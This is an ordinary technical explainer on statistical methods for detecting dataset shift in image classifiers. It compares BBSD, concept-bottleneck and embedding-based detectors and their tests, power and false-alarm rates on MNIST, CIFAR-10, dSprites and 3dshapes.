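
Rabanser and colleagues then applied BBSD to many kinds of shift that the theory does not cover. One version, BBSDs, compares the classifier's soft outputs, which are its probabilities for all classes. The other, BBSDh, compares only the predicted class. BBSDs was their best detector overall, and anyone with a deployed classifier already has most of the detector, so BBSD became an attractive default.

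### Why BBSDh cannot detect a shift in scale

On dSprites, there is a large group of shifts that BBSDh is certain to miss. Let y be the shape, which is the task label, and s the scale. A shift in scale replaces the weights p(s) by q(s) and leaves the images at each scale unchanged. The distribution of predicted classes on the target is

q(ŷ) = Σ_s q(s) p(ŷ|s)

If the classifier is perfect, ŷ always equals y, so p(ŷ|s) = p(y|s). In dSprites, shape is independent of scale, so p(y|s) = p(y), which is 1/3 for every shape. This factor doesn't depend on s and moves outside the sum:

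q(ŷ) = p(y) Σ_s q(s) = p(y) = p(ŷ)

The last step uses only the fact that the weights sum to 1, so the result is the same no matter which scales the tester removes or how many. BBSDh compares two samples from the same distribution, so even with larger batches it raises an alarm only as often as it would without any shift.

Counting images gives the same result. Removing half of the images with the largest objects leaves 225,280 images of each shape, so a perfect shape classifier still predicts each shape a third of the time.

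Wijaya and colleagues' benchmark met both conditions. The grid makes the factors independent, apart from tiny chance deviations in the random subset they used, and their shape classifier was 100 percent accurate on held-out images. BBSDh's failure to detect shifts in scale or position therefore follows from the design and could have been predicted without an experiment. For 3dshapes, the task label combines shape and scale, so BBSDh can detect shifts in either but not in the three hues or the orientation.

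This is consistent with the theorem about label shift, which assumes that p(x|y) stays the same. Removing large objects changes p(x|y), since hearts are now smaller on average. Lipton and colleagues note that equal prediction frequencies do not generally imply equal image distributions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledged that one can easily construct shifts that a representation hides, but speculated that they may be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary designs them. On dSprites, a balanced dataset and an accurate classifier are enough to hide this shift without an adversary.

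The argument requires only that the predictions have the same frequencies at every scale. A less accurate classifier can therefore be a better detector. If a classifier's only error is to mistake a tenth of the largest squares for ellipses, removing half of the largest objects raises the share of predicted squares from 32.8 to 33.0 percent. BBSDh could in principle detect this change of a quarter of a percentage point, but it would need an enormous batch.

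### What the soft outputs add

BBSDs compares the classifier's predicted probabilities, so it can sometimes detect a shift in scale even when the predicted classes stay the same. The classifier might give "heart" a probability of 0.97 for a small heart, whose outline covers few pixels, and 0.999 for a large one. BBSDh would miss this difference because it uses only the predicted class.

The effect may be small. Suppose the classifier assigns "heart" a probability above 0.99 for 90 percent of the largest hearts and 60 percent of hearts at every other scale. Removing half of the largest objects then lowers the share of hearts above 0.99 from 65 to 62.7 percent. Only a third of the images show hearts, so the share of all images above 0.99 falls by about 0.8 percentage points. This is consistent with Wijaya and colleagues' finding that BBSDs detected such shifts only in some cases and with large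 batches.

A very confident classifier is not necessarily worse for detecting shift. Both groups applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the soft outputs, and this test depends only on the order of the values, so the difference between 0.9999 and 0.99999 counts as much as the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. However, information is lost when the computer rounds many outputs to exactly 1.

A classifier's confidence is not guaranteed to vary with a given factor. Training rewards the classifier for recognising the shape, so any dependence of its probabilities on scale is a side effect. Two networks with the same accuracy could therefore differ a lot in how well their outputs reveal a shift in scale.

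### When shape and scale are correlated

BBSDh can detect a shift in scale if scale and shape are not independent. For example, a tester could select 60,000 dSprites images, 10,000 at each of the six scales, with 6,000 hearts at the largest scale and 2,800 at each of the others. Hearts then make up 60 percent of the largest objects but still 33.3 percent of all images.

If the tester now removes a random half of the images with the largest objects, the dataset loses 5,000 images, 3,000 of which show hearts. That leaves 17,000 hearts among 55,000 images, or 30.9 percent. The tester selected images only by scale, but the share of hearts has fallen by 2.4 points, and so has the share of predicted hearts.

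The drop equals the change in the largest scale's weight times the difference between the share of hearts at that scale and at the other scales. The change in weight is 7.6 points, as before, and the difference in shares is 60 − 28 = 32 percentage points. In the ordinary grid, the difference in shares is zero. The more strongly the shifted factor correlates with the task label, the more the shift changes the predictions.

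BBSDh still discards most of the information about the shift. If squares and ellipses gain equally, a chi-squared test at the 5 percent level would need roughly 5,000 target images, tested against 15,000 source images, to detect the change in four out of five runs. A detector that measured scale directly would need far fewer. But BBSDh fails completely on dSprites only because the factors are perfectly balanced, and a modest correlation between them is enough to make the shift detectable.

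### A classifier that separates source from target

Another approach is to train a new classifier to tell source images from target images, so that each image is represented by a single guess about which set it came from. Rabanser and colleagues trained the classifier on half of each set and tested it on the remaining images. If its accuracy on those images is significantly above 50 percent, the two distributions must differ.

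This classifier does not discard any factor in advance, because it learns from the target batch. If only the scales have changed, it can learn to use scale. But it needs enough images to find the difference, and the half of the batch used to train it can't be used for the test. Rabanser and colleagues found that it performed badly with 100 or fewer target images but caught up with other methods when batches were larger.

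In the scale example, where half of the largest objects are missing, even the best possible classifier is right only 53.8 percent of the time. A test at the 5 percent level needs about 1,400 held-out images, half of them from the target, to distinguish this accuracy from guessing in four out of five runs. Because the other half of the target batch is used for training, the full batch would have to contain about 1,400 images. A real classifier would need more, since it must learn the difference from the training images.

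*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) still uses this method. The classifier assigns each example to source or target according to its nearest neighbours, and its held-out accuracy estimates how far the distributions differ. This classifier needs no lengthy training, but it depends on a representation in which neighbours are meaningfully similar.

### Predicting every factor

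Wijaya and colleagues' concept bottleneck shift detection (CBSD) addresses BBSD's weakness by training a network to predict every factor, whether or not the task depends on it. The CBSDs variant compares the probabilities for each factor's values, and the CBSDh variant compares the predicted values. Both test each factor separately and raise an alarm if at least one has shifted.

The network is the first part of a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) so that people could inspect and correct a prediction. For a knee X-ray, a first network g predicts features such as bone spurs and the space between the bones, and a second network f predicts the severity of arthritis from these features alone. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the value for bone spurs and get a new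 prediction.

Each training example consists of an image x, its concept labels c and its task label y. There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the images, and f learns to predict the task label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predicted concepts, including their errors.
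- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) presents sequential training as a compromise between independent and joint training. In independent training, f learns from perfect concepts but must later work with imperfect ones. In joint training, g can also pass on information that helps the task but is unrelated to the named concepts.

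Wijaya and colleagues used sequential training. Independent training would have worked equally well for shift detection, because the detector uses only g, which is the same in both. Although g predicted every factor perfectly, the second part of their 3dshapes model was only 91 percent accurate on the task, but this did not affect the detector either. Joint training would affect detection. For instance, if the output for scale also carried information about shape, a shift in shape could look like a shift in scale.

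Koh and colleagues' bird model had one yes-or-no output per concept, such as whether the bird has black wings. The factors in dSprites have up to 40 values, so Kazhdan and colleagues proposed in 2021 giving each factor its own group of outputs, whose probabilities sum to 1. The network then cannot classify the same object as both a square and a heart. For dSprites, this gives 3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32 = 113 outputs, leaving out the constant colour.

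CBSDh runs BBSDh once per factor, using that factor as the task label, so Lipton and colleagues' theorem applies to each factor in turn. For example, removing large objects at random doesn't change how the remaining large objects look, so it is an exact label shift when scale is the label. The network predicts scale perfectly, which makes the confusion matrix for scale invertible, so by the theorem the distribution of predicted scales must change. CBSD's advantage over BBSD on these shifts therefore comes from the additional labels, not from a better statistical test.

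Even the rotation output can be useful, although symmetry makes it unreliable for squares and ellipses. A shift that affects the rotations of all shapes equally still shows up in the predictions for hearts.

Because CBSDh tests each factor separately, it misses shifts that only change how factors occur together, such as An and colleagues' reversed correlation between shape and hue. A task classifier with one class for each combination of shape and hue would reveal that shift. The soft outputs of CBSDs might change, but only if the network's confidence about one factor depends on the other.

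The main drawback is the number of labels required. Wijaya and colleagues trained on 70,000 dSprites images with five varying factors each, or 350,000 factor labels, compared with 70,000 task labels for BBSD. The dataset includes these labels, but elsewhere people have to produce them. Fewer may be enough, but in Kazhdan and colleagues' 2021 experiments on smaller versions of both datasets, a network of this kind needed labels for almost 40 percent of the training images before its average accuracy across the factors exceeded 60 percent.

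The quality of the labels also determines which shifts CBSD can detect. For knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues had radiologists' assessments of ten clinical variables for each image. For the birds, they took a majority vote within each species to remove noise. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, all crows get the label "black wings". The species then determines every concept label. Even perfect predictions of these labels contain no information about variation within a species, so CBSDh would be no better than BBSDh at detecting shifts in that variation.

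### Embeddings from inside the classifier

A classifier computes many intermediate numbers before it outputs class probabilities. The numbers in one of its later layers are called an embedding. They often contain more information than the final output and require no labels beyond those for the task, so recent detectors tend to use them.

*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) presents a detector of this type called DriftLens. The paper uses "concept drift" to mean any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which includes factor shift.

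DriftLens works in four steps:

1. It computes the embeddings of the source images and reduces them with PCA, by default to 150 numbers.
2. It summarises them by their mean and covariance, as if they followed a multivariate normal distribution. It does this once for all images together and once for each predicted class.
3. It draws 10,000 random batches of unshifted data, measures how far each is from the source summary, and sets the alarm threshold after discarding the largest 1 percent of these distances.
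4. It measures the same distance for each new batch and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

The PCA step is necessary because estimating a covariance matrix requires at least as many independent examples as the matrix has dimensions. Many of the embeddings in the study had 768 dimensions, so without PCA, a separate summary for each of three shapes would require at least 3 × 768 = 2,304 images in every batch.

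The separate summaries could be especially useful for detecting shifts in factors that do not affect the task. A shape classifier's embeddings of dSprites images probably vary mostly between shapes. Among the images that the classifier labels as hearts, this variation is gone, and the remaining variation must come from scale, position and rotation. A shift in scale should therefore be easier to detect within one predicted class, although Greco and colleagues did not test this on dSprites.

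Their 17 test cases covered text, images and audio. Most introduced a class absent from the training data. Others kept the same classes but, for example, blurred photographs or tested a gender classifier on faces of East Asian and Southeast Asian people after training it on other groups. DriftLens outperformed four other detectors in 15 of the 17 cases. All five used the same embeddings, so DriftLens's advantage came from how it summarises and compares them.

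Other recent work also uses embeddings. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes them from just before the classification layer of three networks and compares batches from different collections of aerial and satellite images. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) uses a contrastive encoder, a network trained to place similar examples close together and different ones far apart. One of its experiments compared 8,500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 1,500 images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The difference was relatively small, as expected if the generative model had learned its training data well.

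The factors an embedding keeps depend largely on the task its network was trained for. In 2020, Kazhdan and colleagues tried to read each factor from the hidden layers of dSprites classifiers, using 100 images with factor labels. They could read shape accurately from a shape classifier, but the other factors only poorly. They could read both shape and scale from a classifier of the two combined. In their 2021 study, they used 500 labelled images and varied how finely the classifier had to distinguish shapes. Shape became harder to read when the task was only to separate hearts from everything else.

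Similar losses occur with photographs. Koh and colleagues predicted bird attributes from a weighted sum of the numbers inside an ordinary species classifier. The average error was 9.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for a network that had learned the attributes directly.

A factor that is hard to read from one image may still reveal a shift in a large batch. Suppose one number in the embedding is above average for 55 percent of the largest objects and 45 percent of the others. That number is almost useless for judging the scale of a single object. But if a tester removes all the largest objects, the share of images above the old average falls by 1.7 points, which a detector could find with enough images. So when a factor is hard to read, a detector will probably be slow to find a shift in it, but won't necessarily miss it.

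The choice of layer also affects what information the embedding retains. For VGG16, one of their image networks, Greco and colleagues used the last convolutional layer. Unless the network has shrunk the image to a single region, this layer has separate numbers for different regions, so the embedding is likely to retain an object's position. Later layers combine the regions to decide the class, and classifying shape doesn't require them to preserve position.

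## The statistical test and how detection is scored

After reducing each image to a few numbers, a shift detector tests the null hypothesis that the source and target samples come from the same distribution. It computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the samples differ. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) defines the p-value as the probability of an even larger statistic if the null hypothesis is true. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below the significance level α. Rabanser et al. and Wijaya et al. both set α at 5 percent.

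A well-calibrated test at this level raises a false alarm in 5 percent of runs without a shift. A p-value of 0.03 means that samples at least this different would occur in about 3 percent of runs without a shift, not that there is a 3 percent chance that nothing has shifted.

Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift. It increases with the size of the shift and the number of images. A lower α reduces false alarms but also reduces power.

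The choice of test depends on the representation:

| Representation | Test |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels, principal components, random projections, autoencoders, BBSDs, CBSDs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Bonferroni correction, or maximum mean discrepancy |
| BBSDh | Chi-squared on the predicted classes |
| CBSDh | Chi-squared on the predicted values of each factor |
| Source-versus-target classifier | Binomial |

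### Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Bonferroni correction

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single number, such as the classifier's probability for "heart", between the two samples. Let F_p(z) be the share of source values that are at most z, and F_q(z) the same share for the target. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

Z = max_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

For example, suppose the probability for "heart" is at most 0.3 in 60 of 100 source images but only 40 of 100 target images. If the gap is no larger at any other value, Z is 0.20. With 100 images in each sample, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5 percent level, so the detector raises an alarm.

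Most representations contain several numbers, and each needs its own test. Testing 42 principal components at the 5 percent level would produce about two false alarms per run on average. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests K, so the detector raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. The probability of any false alarm is then at most K × α/K = α. This bound holds no matter how the tests depend on each other, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction. The three class probabilities in BBSDs, for instance, always sum to 1, so they cannot vary independently.

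With n images in each sample, the gap must exceed roughly √(ln(2K/α)/n). For n = 100 this gives:

| Representation of dSprites | Tests | Threshold for each p-value | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single number | 1 | 5% | 0.19 |
| BBSDs | 3 | 1.7% | 0.22 |
| Principal components | 42 | 0.12% | 0.27 |
| CBSDs, one test per output | 113 | 0.044% | 0.29 |
| Raw pixels | 4,096 | 0.0012% | 0.35 |

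The correction reduces sensitivity less than the thresholds suggest. Compared with a detector that runs one test, a detector that runs 113 needs a gap only about one and a half times as large, or 2.3 times as many images to find the same gap.

Separate tests can still miss a change in how the numbers occur together. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared tests on five families of artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of the inputs did not. The tests received both inputs and labels. In two of the families, separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with Bonferroni correction detected none of the shifts, while tests on all the columns together detected all of them.

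### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the numbers in a representation together. A kernel κ measures how similar two images' representations a and b are. Rabanser and colleagues used

κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. They set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. The statistic is

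MMD² = (mean similarity within the source) + (mean similarity within the target) − 2 × (mean similarity between source and target)

If the mean similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains that the kernel turns each distribution into a point in an abstract space, and that MMD is the distance between the two points.

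Whether 0.2 is large depends on the data, so a permutation test finds out by shuffling. It pools the images, randomly relabels them as "source" or "target", and computes MMD² again. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (B + 1)

If 20 of 999 shuffles reach 0.2, then p = 21/1,000 = 0.021, and the detector raises an alarm. *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2023) shows that this formula keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. According to *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024), this holds for batches of any size as long as the pooled examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Images drawn at random from dSprites are exchangeable when there is no shift, but consecutive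 video frames usually are not.

The main drawback of MMD is that it compares every pair of images, so doubling both samples quadruples the computation. Rabanser and colleagues used it only for batches of up to 1,000 images. Pullu and colleagues used an approximation called random Fourier features, which requires computation that grows only in proportion to the number of examples. In their image experiments, it detected shifts about as well as exact MMD.

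Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate tests performed about as well overall as MMD, despite the heavy correction. For BBSDs, the separate tests were clearly better, detecting 70 percent of shifts with 1,000 target images, compared with 50 percent for MMD on the same classifier outputs. A likely reason is that a confident classifier's probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, where small differences hardly affect the distances that MMD uses but still change the order of the values.

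### Chi-squared and binomial tests

BBSDh and CBSDh produce categories, so the test compares counts. Let O be the number of images observed in a category and E the number expected if both samples had the same proportions. The statistic sums over all categories in both samples:

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E

Suppose a classifier predicts 34 squares, 33 ellipses and 33 hearts in 100 source images, and 20 squares, 40 ellipses and 40 hearts in 100 target images. The expected counts in each sample are 27, 36.5 and 36.5, so X² is about 5.0. Three classes give two degrees of freedom, so the 5 percent threshold is 5.99. The p-value is 0.08, so the detector doesn't raise an alarm, although the share of squares is 14 points lower in the target sample. If both samples were twice as large with the same proportions, X² would double and the p-value would fall to 0.007.

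The test for a source-versus-target classifier uses only its number of correct guesses on held-out images. If half of these images come from each distribution and there is no shift, this number follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of 0.5. With 100 held-out images, 60 correct guesses give a two-sided p-value of 0.057 and 61 give 0.035, so the detector needs at least 61 to report a shift at the 0.05 level.

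*Conformal C2ST* (2025) presents a more powerful test for such classifiers. In an experiment with small photographs that had been blurred, swirled or covered in noise, the new test outperformed the ordinary one at every severity, even when the classifier was weak.

### How many images the scale example needs

Suppose a network reads the scale of every dSprites object correctly, and a tester removes half of the largest objects, which lowers their share from 1/6 to 1/11. The following calculation, which is original and not from either benchmark paper, gives the number of images a chi-squared test needs to detect this shift in 80 percent of runs.

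With 500 images in each sample, the average counts are:

| | Source | Target | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest scale | 83.3 | 45.5 | 11.1 |
| Each of the other five scales | 83.3 | 90.9 | 0.33 |

For two samples of equal size, each category contributes (source count − target count)² / (source count + target count). The total is 11.1 + 5 × 0.33 = 12.8. In general, the shift contributes

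n × Σ (p_i − q_i)²/(p_i + q_i) = 0.0256 n

where n is the number of images in each sample, and p_i and q_i are the shares of scale i in the source and target.

With six categories, X² has five degrees of freedom, so it averages about 5 without a shift, and the 5 percent threshold is 11.07. The shift here raises that average by 0.0256n, where n is the number of images in each sample. Tables of the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes X² when there is a shift, show that 80 percent power requires an increase of 12.83. This gives n = 12.83/0.0256, or about 500 images in each sample. With that many images and the shift present, X² averages about 18.

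CBSDh tests five factors in dSprites, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each p-value to 1 percent. This raises the required contribution to 17.87 and n to about 700. If the source sample contains all 15,000 validation images, the target batch can be smaller, about 315 images for a single test and 440 with the correction.

The same calculation for other knockouts of the largest scale gives:

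| Share of largest objects removed | Total variation distance | Images in each sample, one test | Images in each sample, corrected for five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 17,000 | 24,000 |
| 50% | 7.6% | 500 | 700 |
| 100% | 16.7% | 70 | 100 |

Detecting the weakest knockout requires more images than the largest batch in the benchmark contains, even though the network makes no errors. For small shifts, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of images required.

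The shift's contribution grows in proportion to n, so with enough images it exceeds any fixed threshold, and the test will detect any difference in the frequencies of the predicted values, however small. MMD with a suitable kernel, such as the one above, does the same for any difference that the representation preserves. If the representation removes the difference, as BBSDh does with a perfect shape classifier, the contribution is zero for every n.

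A very small p-value is therefore not evidence of a large shift. When Rabanser and colleagues investigated the alarm on the standard MNIST split, they found that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference doesn't look significant to the human eye.

### Detection accuracy and false alarms

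Wijaya and colleagues define detection accuracy as the number of times a method correctly classifies where a shift exists, divided by the number of experiments. If every experiment contains a shift, this is the share of runs with an alarm, which estimates power. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) uses the clearer name "power" for the share of repeated tests that reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. "Detection rate" is also less misleading than "accuracy", because ordinary accuracy would fall if a detector raised false alarms.

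A detector that always raises an alarm has a detection rate of 100 percent, so this figure means nothing without the false-alarm rate. Pullu and colleagues provide a striking example. They inserted artificial changes into a table with 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, an online retailer, and ran five tests on successive parts of it:

| Test | Alarms where they had inserted a change | Alarms elsewhere |
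|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, each column | 100% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, random projections | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD | 100% | 98% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 48% | 10% |
| MMD with random Fourier features | 40% | 3% |

The sliced Wasserstein distance compares the samples along many random directions. MMD with random Fourier features has the lowest detection rate of the five methods, but Pullu and colleagues judged it the most consistent. The three methods with the highest detection rates were useless as alarms. Pullu and colleagues blame the column-by-column test's failure on columns of identification numbers, which differed between the source and target samples because of how the researchers had selected the rows. This created a gap of about 0.20, which hid the gap of 0.06 from the inserted change. Some of the alarms elsewhere were not errors, since the table also contained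 natural changes.

A badly chosen threshold can also cause false alarms on images. In 60 comparisons without a shift, a fixed threshold for the sliced Wasserstein distance produced false alarm rates of 50 to 100 percent, depending on the batch size.

Wijaya and colleagues included runs without a shift, but their text gives no false-alarm rate. This matters for CBSDh, which raises an alarm if at least one factor has shifted. They mention the Bonferroni correction for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but not for the chi-squared tests. Without a correction, five independent tests at the 5 percent level would raise a false alarm in 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 percent of runs without a shift, and the six tests for 3dshapes in 26 percent. CBSDh would then have an unfair advantage over BBSDh, which runs only one test, but the advantage would be too small to explain a detection rate near 100 percent.

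*Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) measures the detection rate by comparing real handwritten digits with fake ones, and the false alarm rate by comparing two samples of real digits.

Both rates are also uncertain. With 100 runs and a true detection rate of 50 percent, the estimate will usually fall between 40 and 60 percent. To avoid relying on one significance level, Cobb and Van Looveren's *Context-Aware Drift Detection* plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible level and reports the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. It checks calibration separately, by testing whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when there is no shift.

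### How the mix of shifts affects the ranking

Published detection rates are often averages over many kinds of shift. Rabanser and colleagues' two best methods were BBSDs with separate tests and an untrained autoencoder with MMD. With 1,000 target images, their detection rates were:

| Kind of shift | BBSDs | Untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (three intensities) | 40% | 46% |
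| Rotation, translation and zoom (three intensities) | 86% | 73% |
| Adversarial changes, designed to mislead the classifier | 83% | 40% |
| Class knockout | 40% | 30% |
| Image edits combined with changed class frequencies (two versions) | 100% | 93% |
| Average of all ten | 70% | 61% |

BBSDs performs best on average across the ten shifts, but the autoencoder would perform best on a benchmark that contained only noise shifts. The average is useful in practice only if the mix of shifts resembles those likely in deployment, and these ten were not chosen to match those.

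The choice of dataset has a similar effect. Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this benchmark and found that MMD detected 60 percent of class knockouts in MNIST but only 27 percent in CIFAR-10. On dSprites, BBSDh's average detection rate depends even more on the mix of shifts. It could be close to 100 percent if all the shifts were large changes in shape, but only about 5 percent if they were all changes in scale.

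### Repeated tests and live monitoring

These detection rates are for a single test on one batch, but the operator of a deployed model may test new images every day. If the daily tests were independent and each had a 5 percent false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. The first would come after 20 days on average. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) also warns that repeated testing without adjustment causes unacceptable rates of false alarm.

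The daily tests are rarely independent, because they usually use the same source sample. If that sample happens to contain too few large objects, every later batch will tend to look shifted.

Many monitors also test a sliding window of the most recent images, so consecutive tests share most of their data. This overlap makes false alarms rarer by an unknown amount. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every new observation, with α set at 1 in 1,000. Independent tests would have given a false alarm about every 1,000 steps. The average time to a false alarm was 11 times as long with a window of 100 observations, and 72 times as long with a window of 500. The monitor is then also less sensitive to real shifts than its operator intended. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False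 Detection Rates* (2021) addresses this by using simulations to set thresholds that keep the probability of a false alarm known and constant over time.

Live monitoring therefore needs different scores. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use two:

- The average run length is the mean time until a false alarm when nothing changes. It replaces the false-alarm rate.
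- The expected detection delay is the mean time from a change to the alarm, counting only runs in which the alarm comes after the change. It replaces the rate of missed shifts.

Some monitors guarantee a minimum average run length, which is the average number of steps before a false alarm. They keep a running score of the evidence for a change and raise an alarm when it reaches 1/α. Without a change, the expected score when the monitor stops is at most the expected number of steps taken. For α = 0.001, the score must reach 1,000, so the average run length is at least 1,000 steps. Zhou and colleagues' own monitor approximates this guarantee using a sample of data from before the change.

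Rabanser and colleagues left continuous data as an open problem, and Wijaya and colleagues tested only separate batches, so neither benchmark measured run length or delay. The number of images a detector needs still gives a rough idea of the delay. If a model receives 100 images a day, a detector that waits for a fresh batch of 700 can test only once a week. At 80 percent power, its first test misses an average of one in five shifts of the expected size.

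## What was measured on dSprites and 3dshapes

Rabanser and colleagues had found in experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs that a classifier's predicted probabilities (BBSDs) were the best general basis for detecting shifts. Wijaya and colleagues used dSprites and 3dshapes to test whether this still holds when the shift affects a property irrelevant to the classifier's task.

### The baseline on MNIST and CIFAR-10

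MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes. Rabanser and colleagues used 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for training, and from each dataset another 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The task classifier and the source-versus-target classifier were both ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. The other reduced representations had 32 numbers per image.

The table gives the detection rates across all ten kinds of shift, by number of target images:

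| Representation and test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSDs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Sparse random projection, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 15% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| Principal components, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
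| Source-versus-target classifier, binomial | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| BBSDh, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |

BBSDs performed best among the separate tests at every batch size. BBSDh, which uses the same classifier but keeps only the predicted class, performed worst with 10,000 images. Many of the ten shifts altered the pixels, which can make a classifier less confident without changing its prediction. Principal components had no advantage over raw pixels once the batch had at least 100 images.

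Detection rates also depended heavily on how much of the data was shifted. With 100 images, BBSDs detected 25 percent of the shifts that affected a tenth of the data and 64 percent of those that affected all of it. With 10,000 images, these rates rose to 66 and 86 percent.

Class knockouts remained difficult to detect. BBSDs detected none of them with 20 images, 7 percent with 100, 40 percent with 1,000 and 70 percent with 10,000. These low rates are less surprising given how small the shifts were. With ten roughly equal classes, removing a tenth of one class changes the distribution by 0.9 percent, and removing the whole class changes it by 10 percent. The rate for each kind of shift pools 30 runs (two datasets, three affected fractions and five random splits), so 70 percent means 21 detections and nine misses. Ten of the 30 runs removed only a tenth of the class, and they may account for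 most of the misses.

Pullu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated part of the study. With Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels, the median p-value for knockouts fell below 5 percent only with 10,000 images and at least half of the class missing. Their detection rates for three methods differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. The largest differences, about 14 points, were for random projections, and one of these remains unexplained. They did not repeat the experiments with BBSDs or the source-versus-target classifier, so their work supports the baseline in general but does not test the winning method's figures.

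### The shift in MNIST's original split

Rabanser and colleagues found the slanted sixes in MNIST's training set without looking for them. They ran their detectors on the original training and test sets of four datasets, expecting no shift, but detected one in MNIST. They then noticed the sixes because the source-versus-target classifier picked out many of them as the most unusual images. The sixes in the test set leaned less and were more open and better centred.

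Reis and Izbicki (2023), in *Spectral smooth tests for goodness-of-fit*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They estimated the ratio of each image's likelihood under the test distribution to its likelihood under the training distribution, which is 1 everywhere if the distributions are the same. Their test gave a p-value below 0.001 for MNIST as a whole. When they tested each digit separately, only fours and fives had p-values above 0.05. One apparent difference was that sevens with a crossbar were more common in the training set.

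Reis and Izbicki treated the training images as the exact source distribution and ignored the randomness in sampling them, which makes their p-values somewhat too small. This could matter for the digit 1, which has a p-value of 0.01, but hardly for the six digits with p-values below 0.001.

The difference probably has to do with who wrote the digits. MNIST combines the handwriting of students and employees. Its makers rearranged an older collection to make the training and test sets more alike, but evidently didn't fully succeed. A tester who uses the original split as a no-shift control would therefore count correct alarms as false ones. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by splitting the data at random.

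With dSprites and 3dshapes, researchers can make images with a particular attribute rarer and test which detectors pick up the change. They can't directly do the same with slanted sixes in MNIST, because it has no labels for slant or openness.

### The setup on dSprites and 3dshapes

Wijaya and colleagues kept most of the earlier procedure, mainly changing the datasets and factor shifts and adding a new detector, CBSD. The two task classifiers, one for the 3 shapes in dSprites and one for the 32 combinations of scale and shape in 3dshapes, were 100 percent accurate on held-out images.

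Each classifier had three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, with 64, 128 and 128 filters. Two fully connected layers and an output layer followed. The factor network in CBSD had the same architecture except for a separate output layer for each factor. This is a sensible control because it rules out a larger or more modern network as the explanation for CBSD's results.

The factor network is less accurate on position in dSprites, at 87 to 88 percent, but this is probably harmless. Neighbouring positions are only about a pixel apart, so most errors are likely to be off by one step. If 87 percent of predictions are correct and the rest are off by one step, removing all objects at one position still removes most predictions of that position.

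Wijaya and colleagues repeated their 100 runs of each configuration five times to calculate 95 percent confidence intervals. This gives much more precise rates than five random splits. But they report only one set of accuracies per dataset, so they probably trained each network once. If so, the intervals reflect the random choice of images but not differences between networks. This matters most for BBSDs, whose response to scale could vary from one network to the next.

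### Detection by kind of shift

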